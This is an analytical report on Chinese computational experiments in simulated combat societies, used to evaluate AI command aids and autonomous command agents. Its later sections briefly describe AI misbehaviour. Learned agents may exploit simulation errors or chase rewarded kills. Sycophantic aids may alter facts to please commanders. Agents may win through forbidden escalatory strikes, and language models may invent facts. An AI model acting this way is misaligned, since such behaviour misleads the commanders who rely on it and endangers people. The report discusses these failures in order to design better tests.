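# Chinese computational experiments in artificial combat societies for evaluating intelligent command systems

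## Artificial societies and the Chinese work on military command

An artificial society is a computer model in which many simulated actors follow their own rules, and collective behaviour arises from their interactions. Chinese researchers have applied the idea to war. They simulate whole forces, together with their commanders, opponents and surroundings, and run repeated experiments on them to study military command. They use the terms artificial military systems, parallel military systems and parallel battlefields. This report uses "artificial combat society" for all three.

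This work has a practical use in evaluating two kinds of AI software: decision aids, which advise a human commander who still decides, and command agents, which issue orders themselves to simulated or real units. An army would want to know whether such software works before using it in war. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has little recent combat experience to draw on. China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, and China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* describes intense Chinese concern about "peace disease". A simulated force can fight the same battle a thousand times, but it is much harder to establish whether good results in simulation justify trusting the software in a real headquarters.

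### Simulated soldiers

A simple combat model might give each simulated soldier four numbers that set how strongly it tries to move towards an objective, stay out of the enemy's sight, keep close to comrades and follow the commander's order. At every step, the program uses these numbers to score nearby positions and moves the soldier to the best one. Cioppa, Lucas and Sanchez (2004) recount in *Military Applications of Agent-Based Simulations* that the American analyst Andrew Ilachinski worked with very simple models of this sort in the 1990s. He saw flanking manoeuvres, encirclements, retreats and guerrilla-like attacks emerge, even though such a model's code has no rule for flanking.

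Researchers call such models agent-based. An agent is a piece of software that senses its surroundings and acts on them by its own rules. Social scientists had used this approach earlier. In 1971, Thomas Schelling showed that mild preferences about neighbours could produce segregated neighbourhoods. Xue, Zhou and colleagues trace the term "artificial society" to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1991 (*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, 2025). In 1996, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented Sugarscape, a simulated world in which simple rules produced migration and markets.

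The US Marine Corps took up the military version through Project Albert, a programme of its Warfighting Laboratory. Conventional American combat simulations were so detailed that analysts could often do only a small set of runs. Project Albert's models left out most of the detail and finished a battle in seconds or minutes. Using a supercomputing centre on Maui, analysts could run thousands of cases in a day, and sometimes millions.

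In one study that made use of this speed, a US Army captain named Lindquist examined how a force that depends on its data network would fare when communications got worse. In the simulated battle, a Blue battalion attacked a Red force dug into mountains above an airfield in the Caspian region. Many of Blue's most lethal weapons would never see their own targets and relied on reports from other units. To imitate jamming, Lindquist gave each Blue unit two invisible relay points, one good and one poor. When Red jammed the unit, the good relay moved away and messages had to pass through the poor one. The experimenters could then vary the delay, capacity and reliability of the links, as well as factors such as Red's will to fight, and record how long the battle lasted and how many casualties Blue took.

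This is a computational experiment, a planned set of simulation runs in which the experimenter varies chosen factors and compares the outcomes. Cioppa and colleagues wanted to learn which factors matter, how they interact, and at what thresholds the result changes, rather than to predict outcomes. That is a more modest purpose than judging a command agent. A tester can use an exploratory model to find which conditions deserve attention, but somebody deciding whether to field the agent also needs to know how it will perform under them.

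### The ACP approach

In 2004 Fei-Yue Wang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, proposed the ACP method, which combines artificial societies, computational experiments and parallel execution. Wang's *Parallel Control* (2013) takes these steps strictly in that order. Researchers first build an artificial system, which Wang likens to a scientific computer game. They then use it as a laboratory to try out policies or events and assess the possible consequences. Finally, they run the real and artificial systems side by side, using each to correct or guide the other. Wang thought many researchers elsewhere had covered about one and a half of the three steps.

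His most vivid example is an artificial al-Qaeda for counter-terrorism. It would include an artificial bin Laden with the real man's known preferences, whose state would change as the program gathered information from the web. The computational experiment would consist of inventing an event and watching how the artificial organisation reacted. In the last stage, parallel execution, staff would run the artificial organisation during an actual operation and compare it with what they knew of the real one to support their decisions.

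An ordinary simulation, run once to predict an outcome, yields one forecast from one set of assumptions. Computational experiments differ from it more fundamentally in what counts as a good model. An engineer normally wants a model to approximate the real system as closely as possible. Wang argues that nobody can build a true model of human behaviour, so researchers must build an artificial one. On this view, researchers simulate a system when there is an original to copy and run computational experiments when there is none. Xue, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Experiments*, a review Wang co-wrote, treat the actual system as only one of several possible realities. A model may behave differently from it and still count as "equivalent".

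Wang says the goal of parallel control is usually to bring the real system closer to the artificial one, rather than the reverse. This makes sense for a factory, because the manager can choose a target and steer towards it. Wang reports that his group's systems at a petrochemical plant in Maoming added more than 100 million yuan to profit within a year, though he gives no comparison plant. In war, however, an enemy has no reason to move towards somebody else's artificial society. If a command agent wins in a possible world that nobody has tied to the actual one, the win is weak evidence about the next real battle.

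ACP partly addresses this difficulty. Wang distinguishes three uses of a parallel system. For learning and training, the artificial system may differ greatly from the real one and need not run beside it. For experiment and evaluation, the artificial and real systems must exchange information. For control and management, they must do so in real time. Judging a decision aid or a command agent is evaluation, so by ACP's standard a model with no connection to real forces is not enough. In 2013 Wang described ACP as still at an early stage and said its effectiveness and practicality needed deeper testing.

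There is little evidence that the Chinese work descended directly from Project Albert. The two are probably better described as related, since both draw on the wider study of artificial societies. Wang's 2013 paper cites none of the American combat models. It credits Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile programme, who in 1990 published an influential paper on "open complex giant systems" with Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei. It also credits the physicist Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and the philosopher Karl Popper. Xue and colleagues date the shift from toy models to practical ones to the arrival of ACP in 2004, though Wang himself is one of that history's four authors.

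### The groups and what they do

The military papers came several years after the general method. *Parallel Intelligence and CPSS in 30 Years* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ACP in systems that join people, machines and networks, lists the military as one of eight fields of application. The earliest military paper in its bibliography is a 2012 article by Wang on parallel military systems. In 2015 Wang published a design for "command and control 5.0" in the first issue of China's *Journal of Command and Control*. Papers on parallel weapons, parallel tanks and parallel aircraft carriers appeared in the same journal in 2017 and 2018.

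The Institute of Automation supplies most of the theory. It is a civilian institute, but it is not fully separate from the military. *Control 5.0* (Wang, 2016) lists a second address for Wang at the Research Center of Computational Experiments and Parallel Systems, part of the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university in Changsha.

Cheng, Fan and Zhang (2015), researchers at that university, apply the method to equipment. Their paper, *A framework for equipment systems-of-systems effectiveness evaluation using parallel experiments approach*, proposes using parallel experiments to evaluate the overall effectiveness of a "system of systems", a set of separate systems that have to work together. Evaluating the whole set leaves open how to isolate the contribution of the commander, or of the software advising one, because the equipment can make a good plan fail or a poor one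 succeed.

In *Study on The Theory and Technology of Parallel Training*, Dong, Guo and Wang of the Army's armoured forces academy in Beijing complain that directing staff keep interrupting large exercises, give guidance too late and assess the results subjectively. They propose joining real vehicles, crewed simulators and virtual forces (simulated units that act by themselves) in a shared virtual battlefield. Sensors report the state of the real vehicles, the virtual battlefield computes fire and damage, and the results go back to the troops. They have in mind units on the scale of a digitised mechanised division, which they say has seven or eight levels of command and about 300 types of equipment.

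Dong and colleagues explicitly draw on both ACP and the US military's architecture for linking test ranges, and they describe the US Air Force's Red Flag exercises at length. They use ACP loosely. They treat the real vehicles and the simulators as the "artificial systems", and the virtual battlefield as the "computational experiments". In Wang's scheme, the artificial system is the model, and researchers use it to run experiments. A shared battlefield may be excellent for training, but it is an experiment only if someone varies a factor and compares outcomes. Dong and colleagues call their theory a milestone for combat training, but they present only an architecture and report no trial of it.

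The electronics industry's laboratories matter because they develop command information systems, the software and networks through which a headquarters works. Any evaluation needs a faithful version of that software inside the simulated force. *指挥控制系统数字孪生研究* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines digital twins for command and control, which are models that live data keep in step with their originals. Its first author specialises in the overall design of command information systems. According to the paper, command systems are hard to model because they consist mainly of software and mix human with machine work. A tank's shape and top speed can be measured, but much of a headquarters is people reading screens and talking to one another. The paper offers a maturity model, a staged path for developing such twins, and lists the technologies still to be mastered.

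### Hu Xiaofeng's wargames

A separate tradition of computerised wargaming grew up at the PLA's National Defense University in Beijing. In a computerised wargame, human players make the decisions and the computer calculates the consequences. An artificial combat society also replaces the players with software, so researchers can run it unattended as often as they like.

Dean Cheng, an American analyst of the Chinese military, describes the development of PLA wargames in War on the Rocks' *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*. During the 1990s, several Chinese military colleges and headquarters apparently built their own wargames with little coordination, and according to PLA writings of the time, leaders did not trust the results. In 1997 Hu Xiaofeng moved from the National University of Defense Technology to take charge of the work, reportedly on the orders of the Central Military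 Commission, which commands the PLA. His team interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. Its first product, apparently in the early 2000s, was "Whetstone", a series of models for training commanders at the operational level, where they plan whole campaigns. The "Absolute Victory" series then added politics and economics for strategic games.

These systems served chiefly to train people, and Hu's team took the old distrust seriously. When one game reported heavy casualties, the players could see the underlying algorithms and work out why. An evaluator of AI would want to be able to do the same. A technical gap remains between such games and parallel execution. In *Digital twin battlefield*, Xiong and Li (2025) explain that a wargame model receives its battlefield data before play begins, while live data correct a digital twin as it runs.

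Both traditions go back to Qian Xuesen. Hu was among the first students in Qian's department of systems engineering and mathematics, and Wang built ACP on Qian's ideas about complex systems. The two traditions met in public in September 2017, when the National Defense University's Joint Operations Academy hosted a national forum on AI and wargaming. The Institute of Automation brought a command agent called Prophet 1.0, which beat human teams seven to one with no human help. According to China Brief, Hu was by then exploring AI for wargames himself, including a more intelligent "blue force", the PLA's term for the units that play the enemy. The institute and the game connected the two sides at the forum, but nothing in China Brief's account indicates that Prophet's makers used ACP to build or test it.

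### Verification, validation and the open record

A simulation needs two checks before anyone draws conclusions from it. Verification tests whether the program does what its designers specified, and validation tests whether the model matches the real world well enough for a stated use.

Lindquist's relay points show the difference between verifying a model and validating it. To verify that part of the model, a programmer would jam a simulated unit and confirm that its messages switch to the poor relay, with the delay and error rate specified in the design. To validate it, someone would need evidence from real radios and troops that jamming degrades a battalion's picture of the battlefield in roughly this way, and a program that passes verification can still fail this test.

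Whether a model is adequate depends on its stated use. Two invisible relays may be adequate for finding out whether delay matters more than range. They would be a poor basis for certifying that a command agent copes with jamming, since the agent might only have learned how those particular relays behave. Xue and colleagues recognise this when they grade models from highly abstract to highly realistic, and note that abstract ones can offer insight without giving results that a decision-maker can apply directly. Their framework ends with a validation step covering data, process and results. However, they concede that researchers have not agreed on how to prove a computational model valid or equivalent to its original, which is a serious gap in a method meant for evaluation.

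Outsiders can judge the Chinese work only from what its researchers choose to publish. The open sources are journal papers, a larger number of abstracts, technical standards from professional societies, and analyses by foreigners. Many of the papers are frameworks that describe how a system should work, often in the present tense, so a quick reader can easily mistake a proposal for an achievement. The foreign analyses rely heavily on Chinese press reports and PLA writings, and their writers have their own purposes. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese naval journal, 張 warns that systems such as Prophet could see through the concealment on which Taiwan's forces rely, and urges the navy to develop ways of corrupting their data. The article is useful evidence of what a likely opponent fears, but not of how well the systems perform.

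Most of the missing material is what an evaluator would ask for first: the code, the performance figures for weapons and sensors, the doctrine that the simulated commanders follow, the runs that went badly, and the exercise records needed to check the model. Even for the Prophet result, foreign readers received a score but no description of the forces on each side or the rules of the game. Where no validation study has appeared, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody carried one out or the PLA keeps it classified.

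## Choosing the command system and the claim to be tested

The significance of Prophet 1.0's seven-to-one win over human teams in 2017 depends on what the PLA wanted the program for. If it wanted a practice opponent for officers, a program that beats most teams may already be good enough. If it wanted an adviser for a headquarters, the score is nearly irrelevant, because Prophet played alone rather than advising officers. If it wanted software to command real units, it would also need to know how the program performs under conditions the game left out.

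Before building a model, an evaluator must decide which software to test and establish what someone claims it can do. Published methods for computational experiments tend to start after this stage. *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents* (2024), a survey, divides the method into five steps: modelling the artificial society, building the experimental system, designing the experiments, analysing them and verifying them. That order suits a researcher who wants to explore how a society behaves, but in an evaluation the claim must come first because it determines how realistic the model must be.

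### Aids, agents and simulated commanders

Chinese authors use much the same vocabulary for decision aids, command agents and the simulated commanders that help test them. *A New Paradigm of Parallel Command & Control and Management* (李, 鞠 et al., 2024) proposes a software decision aid that would support commanders throughout a joint operation, with help suited to each level of command and each person. It is intended to reduce commanders' mental load and simplify their decisions.

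A year later, *Parallel unmanned command and control system based on PREA loop* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a command agent for unmanned forces and listed full autonomy as a requirement. The two papers share two authors, Fei-Yue Wang and Fei Aiguo, and much of their theory. Yet only a test of the aid would have to include officers, and success with one system would give an army little evidence about the other.

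Simulated commanders are part of the test equipment. In *Preliminary Discussion of Command and Control Modeling in Warfare Simulation*, 李, 刘 and 毕 (2013) want to model command inside combat simulations so that large simulations need fewer real troops and human factors disturb the results less. In *Research on simulation modeling of C2 entity's behavior*, Zhao, Qian and Song (2013) treat modelling how command posts behave as the central problem in evaluating command equipment by simulation. Jia Chenxing's virtual commander has a similar role.

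Software that stands in for a human commander should be realistic. If tired colonels misread reports, a simulated colonel should misread them too, and one that won every battle would be a poor substitute. A command agent, however, is supposed to win, so researchers who use one program in both roles have to specify whether they are measuring its realism or its ability to win.

Even a single product may need several claims. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, describe a decision aid that uses a language model to turn intelligence reports into structured records, link facts in a knowledge graph, draft plans and plot units on a map. They report that commanders could carry out the drafted plans only to a limited extent and that the model may invent facts. An army might reasonably accept the map plotter, whose errors an officer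 can often see, and reject the planner.

### A command loop for unmanned forces

Li and colleagues' system follows the PREA loop (planning, readiness, execution, assessment). The loop goes back at least to a 2019 paper by Yang Dongsheng and Zhang Weiming, which Chen and colleagues cite in their work on digital twins. Western officers are more used to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

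Yang and his co-authors later combined the two. *Design of Command Information System Based on Parallel C2 and Edge C2* (2024), by 彭, 吴 and colleagues, takes the Chinese taxi app Didi as its model. A headquarters running the PREA loop works out what a mission requires and issues a list of tasks. Units at the edge of the network, running the OODA loop, interpret the tasks, receive recommendations of available forces and form temporary teams. This division complicates testing because either the headquarters or the team may be at fault when a mission fails.

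In Li and colleagues' design, the loop might begin when a commander decides to send a group of drones to destroy a mobile missile launcher. During planning, the software predicts how the situation may develop, drafts plans and simulates them. It might compare searching a valley with every drone against keeping a few in reserve. In the readiness stage, it turns the chosen plan into orders and prepares the drones to carry them out. During execution, the drones operate autonomously while the system monitors them. During assessment, the software describes the physical battlefield and judges how effective the operation has been. If the drones have hit a decoy, the loop starts again.

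The design thus automates every step from observing the battlefield to acting on it, including issuing orders. Li and colleagues provide for monitoring, but in their abstract they reserve no decision for a human.

The product itself uses simulation at the planning stage. 吴 and 陆, in *Embedment Research of Simulation Decision System in C2 System*, similarly propose a decision aid that embeds an online simulation in the command system to help generate plans during an operation. A built-in simulation can mislead testers. If it overrates the drones' cameras, the software will favour plans that rely on cameras, and those plans will do well in any test that uses the same simulation. An independent test needs a different model, preferably from a different team.

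Another reason for caution is Xiong and Li's complaint that current combat simulation models lag behind the situation and that users cannot update the physical models. A planner relying on such a model would be choosing among plans using outdated information about the battle.

The loop's assessment stage does not solve this problem, because the software assesses the battle at that stage without being evaluated itself. Li and colleagues describe an architecture and the technologies it requires. They report no tests in simulation or with real drones in their abstract.

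### Digital twins and earlier parallel designs

The maturity model of Chen and colleagues grades the digital twin of a command system, which reproduces the system's software, the behaviour of its commanders and its communication links. They expect such twins to help in planning, building and operating command systems. A mature twin would be a good place to test a command agent, since the agent would face the same message delays and awkward interfaces as in the real headquarters. But a high grade for the twin does not show that the agent performs well. *Digital twin system Dependability test and evaluation method* (2025), a standard from China's simulation society (中国仿真学会) that took effect in October 2025, also evaluates only the twin.

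Chen and colleagues point out that a parallel system, unlike a digital twin, does not have to match the original system part by part. Testing whether an agent's orders reach a brigade in time requires a close match, at least for the communication links. Exploring how an enemy might respond to a new tactic requires a less exact match.

They list human initiative among the problems still to solve. It is particularly awkward for an evaluator because a real brigade commander may rightly ignore an order that a simulated one would obey, and the agent's plan then unfolds differently in the field than in simulation.

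Earlier parallel designs had narrower purposes. In *Parallel Simulation System for Aircraft Formation*, 陈, 孙 and 刘 (2016) divide a single aircraft into parts and their functions, then set out the framework and workflow of a parallel simulation for commanding a formation. They would model units at several levels of detail to save computing power. This is sensible for planning, but a tester would have to check that the coarsely modelled units do not decide the outcome of the fight.

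许, 张 and colleagues (2017), in *The Parallel System Research of Civil Military Linkage for Anti-terrorism*, begin with the complaint that joint plans between the army and civil authorities do not fit actual conditions and that the response to attacks comes too late. They apply ACP to decisions in cities and mountains and describe how a parallel system would work in a border operation. Their complaint at least suggests a testable claim, that the system shortens the response.

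Neither group's abstract goes as far as the full autonomy that Li and colleagues want, and neither reports a test. *Digital Parallel Battlefield* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later review of the field, found no unified theory, lagging technical standards, and weak coordination across domains. It is therefore risky to apply a result from one parallel system to another, because two groups may use the same name for quite different software.

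### Six claims and the evidence for them

Once an evaluator has named the system, six claims cover most of what an army might want to know about it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The software runs correctly | Code checks, and runs that compare its output with the specification |
| It beats named opponents in named scenarios | Repeated games with known forces, rules and opponents, including scenarios its developers never saw |
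| It withstands disruption | Runs in which testers cut links, insert false reports and destroy command posts, with increasing severity |
| It improves human decisions | Comparisons of officers planning the same kinds of operation with and without it |
| It avoids forbidden or escalatory acts | A written list of such acts, a log of every order, and testers who try to provoke violations |
| It will perform in a real war | A simulation checked against real forces, field trials against a thinking opponent and, eventually, combat records |

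Later claims are generally harder to support, but a system can satisfy a later claim and fail an earlier one. For example, an agent that never fires will avoid escalation but lose every battle. Some claims also do not apply to every system. The claim that a system improves its user's decisions does not apply to a fully autonomous agent, because it has no user.

Prophet's score supports only a claim about specific opponents in specific scenarios. Turning wins, losses and delays into a fair score is a separate problem.

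Li and colleagues say that unmanned forces need command systems that resist damage. To test whether a system does, an evaluator would have to specify the damage. For example, the evaluator might destroy one relay drone, then two, then half of them, and record when the group stops completing its mission. False data need separate runs, because a system can survive the loss of a sensor and still accept false readings from one that the enemy has fooled. The Taiwanese naval article on PLA wargaming recommended this kind of attack.

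A decision aid should be judged mainly by whether it improves decisions, rather than by its speed or convenience. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, warned in June 2026 of models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. A commander might like such an aid, work faster with it and become more confident in a bad plan. A satisfaction questionnaire would not detect this, nor would a simulation in which a virtual commander accepts every recommendation. The mental load that 李 and colleagues hope to reduce is worth measuring, but an officer can also feel less burdened because he has stopped checking the aid's recommendations.

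Testers need to check for forbidden acts separately, because an agent can commit them and still have a high win rate. For example, an agent might win 95 battles in 100 by striking an enemy's nuclear command posts, which may start a far worse war. Testers also have to record the orders that a safety filter blocked, since these show what the agent would have done without the filter. Even a thousand runs without a violation cannot rule out one that occurs once in several thousand, so testers should deliberately search for the situations most likely to cause one.

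The claim about real war is harder to test. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey that covers ACP among other methods, treats the gap between simulation and reality as a central problem even for cars. It proposes using data from the real system to build and calibrate the artificial one. Car makers can collect such data on public roads every day. The PLA can collect data on its own units in exercises, but it has hardly any on how a particular enemy would fight it.

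### The record of fielding decisions

There is no known public record of the PLA fielding command software on the basis of computational experiments. The closest case is an aid for planning air strikes that the PLA Air Force disclosed in 2026. Łysoń (2026) describes it in *Chiny przyspieszyły najtrudniejszą część wojny*, drawing on a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. A team under Senior Colonel Deng Jianping developed the software. It ranks targets, assigns units, helps choose weapons and arranges the waves of an attack, but humans remain responsible for the decision.

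The aid passed a live-fire test with missiles and guided bombs, and later supported an exercise with more than 100 tactical units. The air force has reportedly used it many times. This is better evidence than a design paper, since real crews flew on plans the software had helped to make. Still, hitting the targets mostly shows that the plan was workable. As Łysoń points out, outsiders do not know how fast the system plans, how often staff correct it, whether it does better than an ordinary staff or how it would handle deception. They also do not know whether it uses simulation, or whether simulated trials influenced the decision to adopt it.

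Deng's system fits the official line that a human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched *PLA Daily* for articles asserting this and counted 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Lim cautions that keyword counts show what the institution has authorised, not what officers believe or what engineers are building. But if the PLA keeps to this line, the most important claim for its headquarters software will be that it improves human decisions, which experiments without humans cannot establish.

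In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). The account of his remarks does not specify what such a test should contain or what role simulation should play in it.

The PLA has expanded a command system after a successful trial before. In 1973 Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in "command automation" within the missile force (Kania, 2025, *Command Confrontation*). After a promising demonstration, the Central Military Commission decided in 1978 to extend the effort to the whole military. The early projects worked as proofs of concept, but the resulting systems were fragmented and could share little information between services. The PLA was still trying to standardise them in the early 2000s.

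## Building a simulated force with simulated commanders

The claim under test determines how much of a war a modeller has to build. Testing whether a command agent copes with jamming requires a detailed radio network but probably no civilians, while testing whether it avoids forbidden acts requires civilians and perhaps an enemy government that can escalate. *Tutorial on the Engineering Principles of Combat Modeling and Distributed Simulation* (Tolk, 2019) lists the main components of a combat model as the environment, movement, weapon effects, sensing, communications and decision-making. Engineers can measure much of this on a test range, but not decision-making, which matters most when testing command software.

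### Units, ground and radio links

A modeller begins by deciding what counts as one unit. A tank company could be a single agent with one position and one strength figure, or ten agents, one for each tank. *MLC-Agent* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) advises keeping an individual's essential characteristics and dropping details that do not matter to the model. Which details matter depends on the test. A company modelled as a single agent cannot leave three tanks behind at a ford, so it cannot be used to test how command software handles a scattered force.

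Zhang and colleagues, who write about artificial societies in general, define an agent by seven elements: Agent = ⟨R, S, E, Y, A, M, N⟩. For a simulated tank, R would hold fixed traits such as top speed, and S would hold changing ones such as fuel and damage. E is what the crew perceives, M is what they remember, and Y is how they decide. A is the set of actions they can take, and N is the set of constraints on those actions, such as an order not to fire first. At each step, the program combines these elements to choose an action and then updates the tank's state.

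A modeller can get the accuracy of a tank's gun from firing trials and the tank's breakdown rate from maintenance logs. The modeller depends on intelligence estimates for the enemy's tanks, and crews' behaviour under fire is even harder to establish.

*Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents* suggests representing the ground as a grid. The modeller then chooses the cell size, and a cell 100 metres wide is too coarse to show a ditch where a platoon might have sheltered. Elevation maps, satellite images and weather records are good sources of data for the grid.

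Each radio link needs a delay, a capacity and a chance of failure, which signal logs from exercises could supply. But a report can arrive in two seconds and lie unread for ten minutes, and a model that omits this wait will make the simulated headquarters much faster than the real one. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Command and Control Model Based on Complex Information Relation Integration*, therefore trace how data turn into information, intelligence and knowledge as they pass between equipment, networks and people. They argue that a single OODA loop cannot describe several people deciding together, and they propose a network of linked loops.

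### The chain of command, the opponent and civilians

The modeller next chooses which levels of command get their own decision-maker and how much freedom each one has. Armies often use mission-type orders, which state a goal and let the subordinate choose how to achieve it. Older programs could not process such orders as officers normally write them. *Communication Mission-Type Orders to Virtual Commanders* (Kleiner, Carey and Beach, 1998) proposed changing how officers write them.

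Chinese researchers have modeled command at several levels. *Research on Agent-based Command Decision Simulation*, by Cui, Chu and Li at an information-systems laboratory in Nanjing, models tactical commanders. In *The Research on AOS Cognitive Modeling and Construction Method*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a cognitive model of command decisions in joint operations, where they say information is growing and the time to decide is shrinking. The best data for such models would be time-stamped orders from exercises, and interviews. Doctrine manuals are easier to get, but they describe what commanders should do, so a simulated staff that always follows them may be more orderly than any real one.

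The simulated opponent can follow a fixed script, follow doctrinal rules, or adapt. A script makes runs easy to compare, but a command agent can learn it. If the enemy column always takes the northern road, the agent will win by waiting beside that road. An adaptive enemy can counter this trick, but it may come to fight unlike any existing army. Foreign manuals, observed exercises and recent wars can all inform the choice. A team should also be wary of giving the enemy its own habits of thought, which is easy to do when the same officers advise on both sides. Rating the fighting skill of these virtual forces is a separate problem.

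Many combat models have no civilians, so their runs cannot show an agent harming them, and an agent trained in such a model will act as if no civilians are present. For modellers who want to include civilians, *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents* describes how to reconstruct individuals from group statistics, so that a simulated town has the right number of people, with the right ages, homes and social ties. A census can supply most of this information, but it contains little about what people do when shelling starts. For that, the modeller would need records of real evacuations.

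### Jia's virtual commander

*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) is the best-known Chinese attempt to fill the top post in a simulated force. Jia, Ming and Ge, of the Joint Operation College of the National Defense University in Shijiazhuang, want to test plans for joint operations in simulations without human participants. They say this is hard to do widely because the command posts in existing joint simulations cannot make intelligent decisions. Human officers can make the decisions instead, but there are too few of them for many repeated runs. For example, simulating one campaign plan 500 times would require a general to command the same campaign 500 times.

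Jia and colleagues propose a program that takes the commander's place at the joint campaign level and is meant to imitate a human commander's thinking and actions. They define its role, set out a framework, and design three models within it. The thinking model presumably represents how a commander reaches a decision, and the behaviour model what the commander then does. The simulation model would put both into a form that a computer can run.

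All three models rest on naturalistic decision theory, which grew out of studies of experienced people working under time pressure. The psychologist Gary Klein found in the 1980s that fireground commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as similar to one they had seen before, recalled an action that had suited it, imagined carrying the action out, and went ahead if they saw no serious problem. A virtual commander built this way might learn that the enemy has destroyed a bridge, retrieve an earlier river crossing from its store of cases, adapt that plan to the new river, check it quickly and issue the order. The imagining step is hard to program, and *Event Prediction for Modeling Mental Simulation in Naturalistic Decision Making* (Kunde, 2005) is a doctoral dissertation on it from the US Naval Postgraduate School.

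The theory suits a program that stands in for a human general, but it also makes the program depend heavily on its store of cases. The PLA has so little recent combat experience that most of the cases would have to come from history, exercises and other simulations. The virtual commander's "experience" could therefore consist largely of assumptions people made earlier.

Press accounts made the work sound more advanced than the paper's abstract does. Chen's South China Morning Post report, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, described a program with "unprecedented supreme command authority" that was "learning and growing fast" in virtual wars. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* added that the program had identified new threats and devised plans to thwart them. The abstract supports the central point that the program commands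 at the campaign level with no human in the loop, though supreme authority here means that no human overrules it inside a simulation. The abstract reports no tests, learning or victories, and claims only "a feasible solution" to a bottleneck.

Other details in the press are plausible, since EurAsian Times quotes the researchers at length. It reports that they gave the program the character of a calm, seasoned strategist, which users can adjust, and capped its memory so that it discards some knowledge when full. The abstract does not support the claim that the program imitates famous generals such as the daring Peng Dehuai. Press reports date the paper to May 2024, but the journal printed it in February 2025, perhaps after an earlier release online.

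The idea dates back to at least 1998, when Kleiner and colleagues were writing about "virtual commanders". *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) describes two additions to an American joint-warfare simulation. One assessed the situation and selected a course of action according to doctrine, and the other biased those decisions towards a particular leadership style.

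A fair test of Jia's program would measure how closely it resembles real commanders. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses a method that would transfer well. It fits a model to one person's play in simple two-player games, then scores the model on how well it reproduces other play by that person that was not used in the fitting. The PLA could fit the virtual commander to a general's decisions in eight exercises and test whether it predicts his decisions in two more. It would have to do better than a simple guess, such as assuming that he always follows doctrine. The same test would show whether the adjustable personality and the capped memory make the program more like a particular commander.

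### New knowledge from simulated battles

Some Chinese researchers expect a simulated force to add to military knowledge as well as test software. Qiu and Zhang (2015), in *Knowledge Engineering in Simulation of Parallel Military System*, describe a military model as existing military knowledge gathered and put into a usable form. They argue that simulation either verifies that knowledge or produces new knowledge. Researchers run computational experiments on the parallel military system and add what they learn about it to the existing knowledge.

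A combat model from the First World War shows why the argument is partly right. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester supposed that each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If there are D defenders and A attackers, all equally skilled, then dD/dt = −kA and dA/dt = −kD, so D² − A² stays constant throughout a fight. If 100 defenders face 100 attackers who arrive in two groups of 50, the defenders finish the first fight with √(100² − 50²), or about 87 soldiers. They finish the second with about 71, having lost about 29 soldiers while eliminating all 100 attackers.

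Few people would guess that figure from the starting assumption, so the model has produced a kind of knowledge. But the figure holds for a real battle only if every soldier can see and shoot at the enemy. In a dense forest, where soldiers meet one at a time and each duel is even, the two sides would lose soldiers at about the same rate, and the attackers would lose no more by arriving in two groups. Both results follow from their assumptions, so running the model again can't show which one applies. That requires looking at how soldiers actually fight in forests.

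Qiu and Zhang's inference from the parallel system to war in general has the same weakness. The results of an experiment on the parallel system apply to war only as far as the two are alike in the respects that matter. That likeness is harder to judge for a large agent-based model than for Lanchester's two equations, because the model may contain thousands of rules and any of them could be producing the result.

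Using a simulation to verify existing knowledge is circular if the simulation is built from that knowledge. If doctrine holds that surrounded troops give up after three days, and the modeller writes this in as a rule, the runs will show that encirclement works. A command agent in that simulation will learn to surround everything and will score well for it. A simulation can still expose contradictions in what an army believes. If a plan sends 300 vehicles an hour over a bridge that can carry 200, the first run will produce a traffic jam that planners may not have noticed before. This result is useful as long as the figure for the bridge is right.

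### Rules, learning and language models

A simulated actor can decide what to do by following written rules, applying what it has learned by trial and error, or using a language model. A rule might make an enemy company withdraw whenever it is outnumbered three to one. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on generating and checking operational plans, credits rule-based simulations with results that people can interpret and reproduce. These simulations are limited by the coverage of their rules and the complexity of their scripts. If no rule covers a fake surrender, for example, the company cannot respond sensibly to one.

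A learned actor plays many simulated battles and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. *Global critic and local actor for campaign-tactic combat management* (Wang, Cui and Li, 2023) uses this kind of approach to control ships, aircraft and ground units in joint-operations software. The modeller no longer has to foresee every situation but must choose the reward, and *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that rewarding enemy casualties or captured territory can reproduce the fallacies of attrition warfare. An actor rewarded for kills may sacrifice its own army to get them. A learned actor can also exploit errors in the simulation that no real commander could use.

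Language models read a description of the situation and write a response, so they can deal with events that nobody foresaw. Zhang and colleagues note that such agents may invent facts outside their role and need a lot of computing power in large simulations, and that natural language is poorly suited to some group behaviour that older models handle with explicit rules. *IFPV* adds that some studies do not tie the language model closely to a quantitative simulation, so the results may only be plausible text. For example, if a language-model general orders a brigade to drive 400 kilometres overnight in a text-only game, the brigade will arrive because no simulation checks whether the move is possible.

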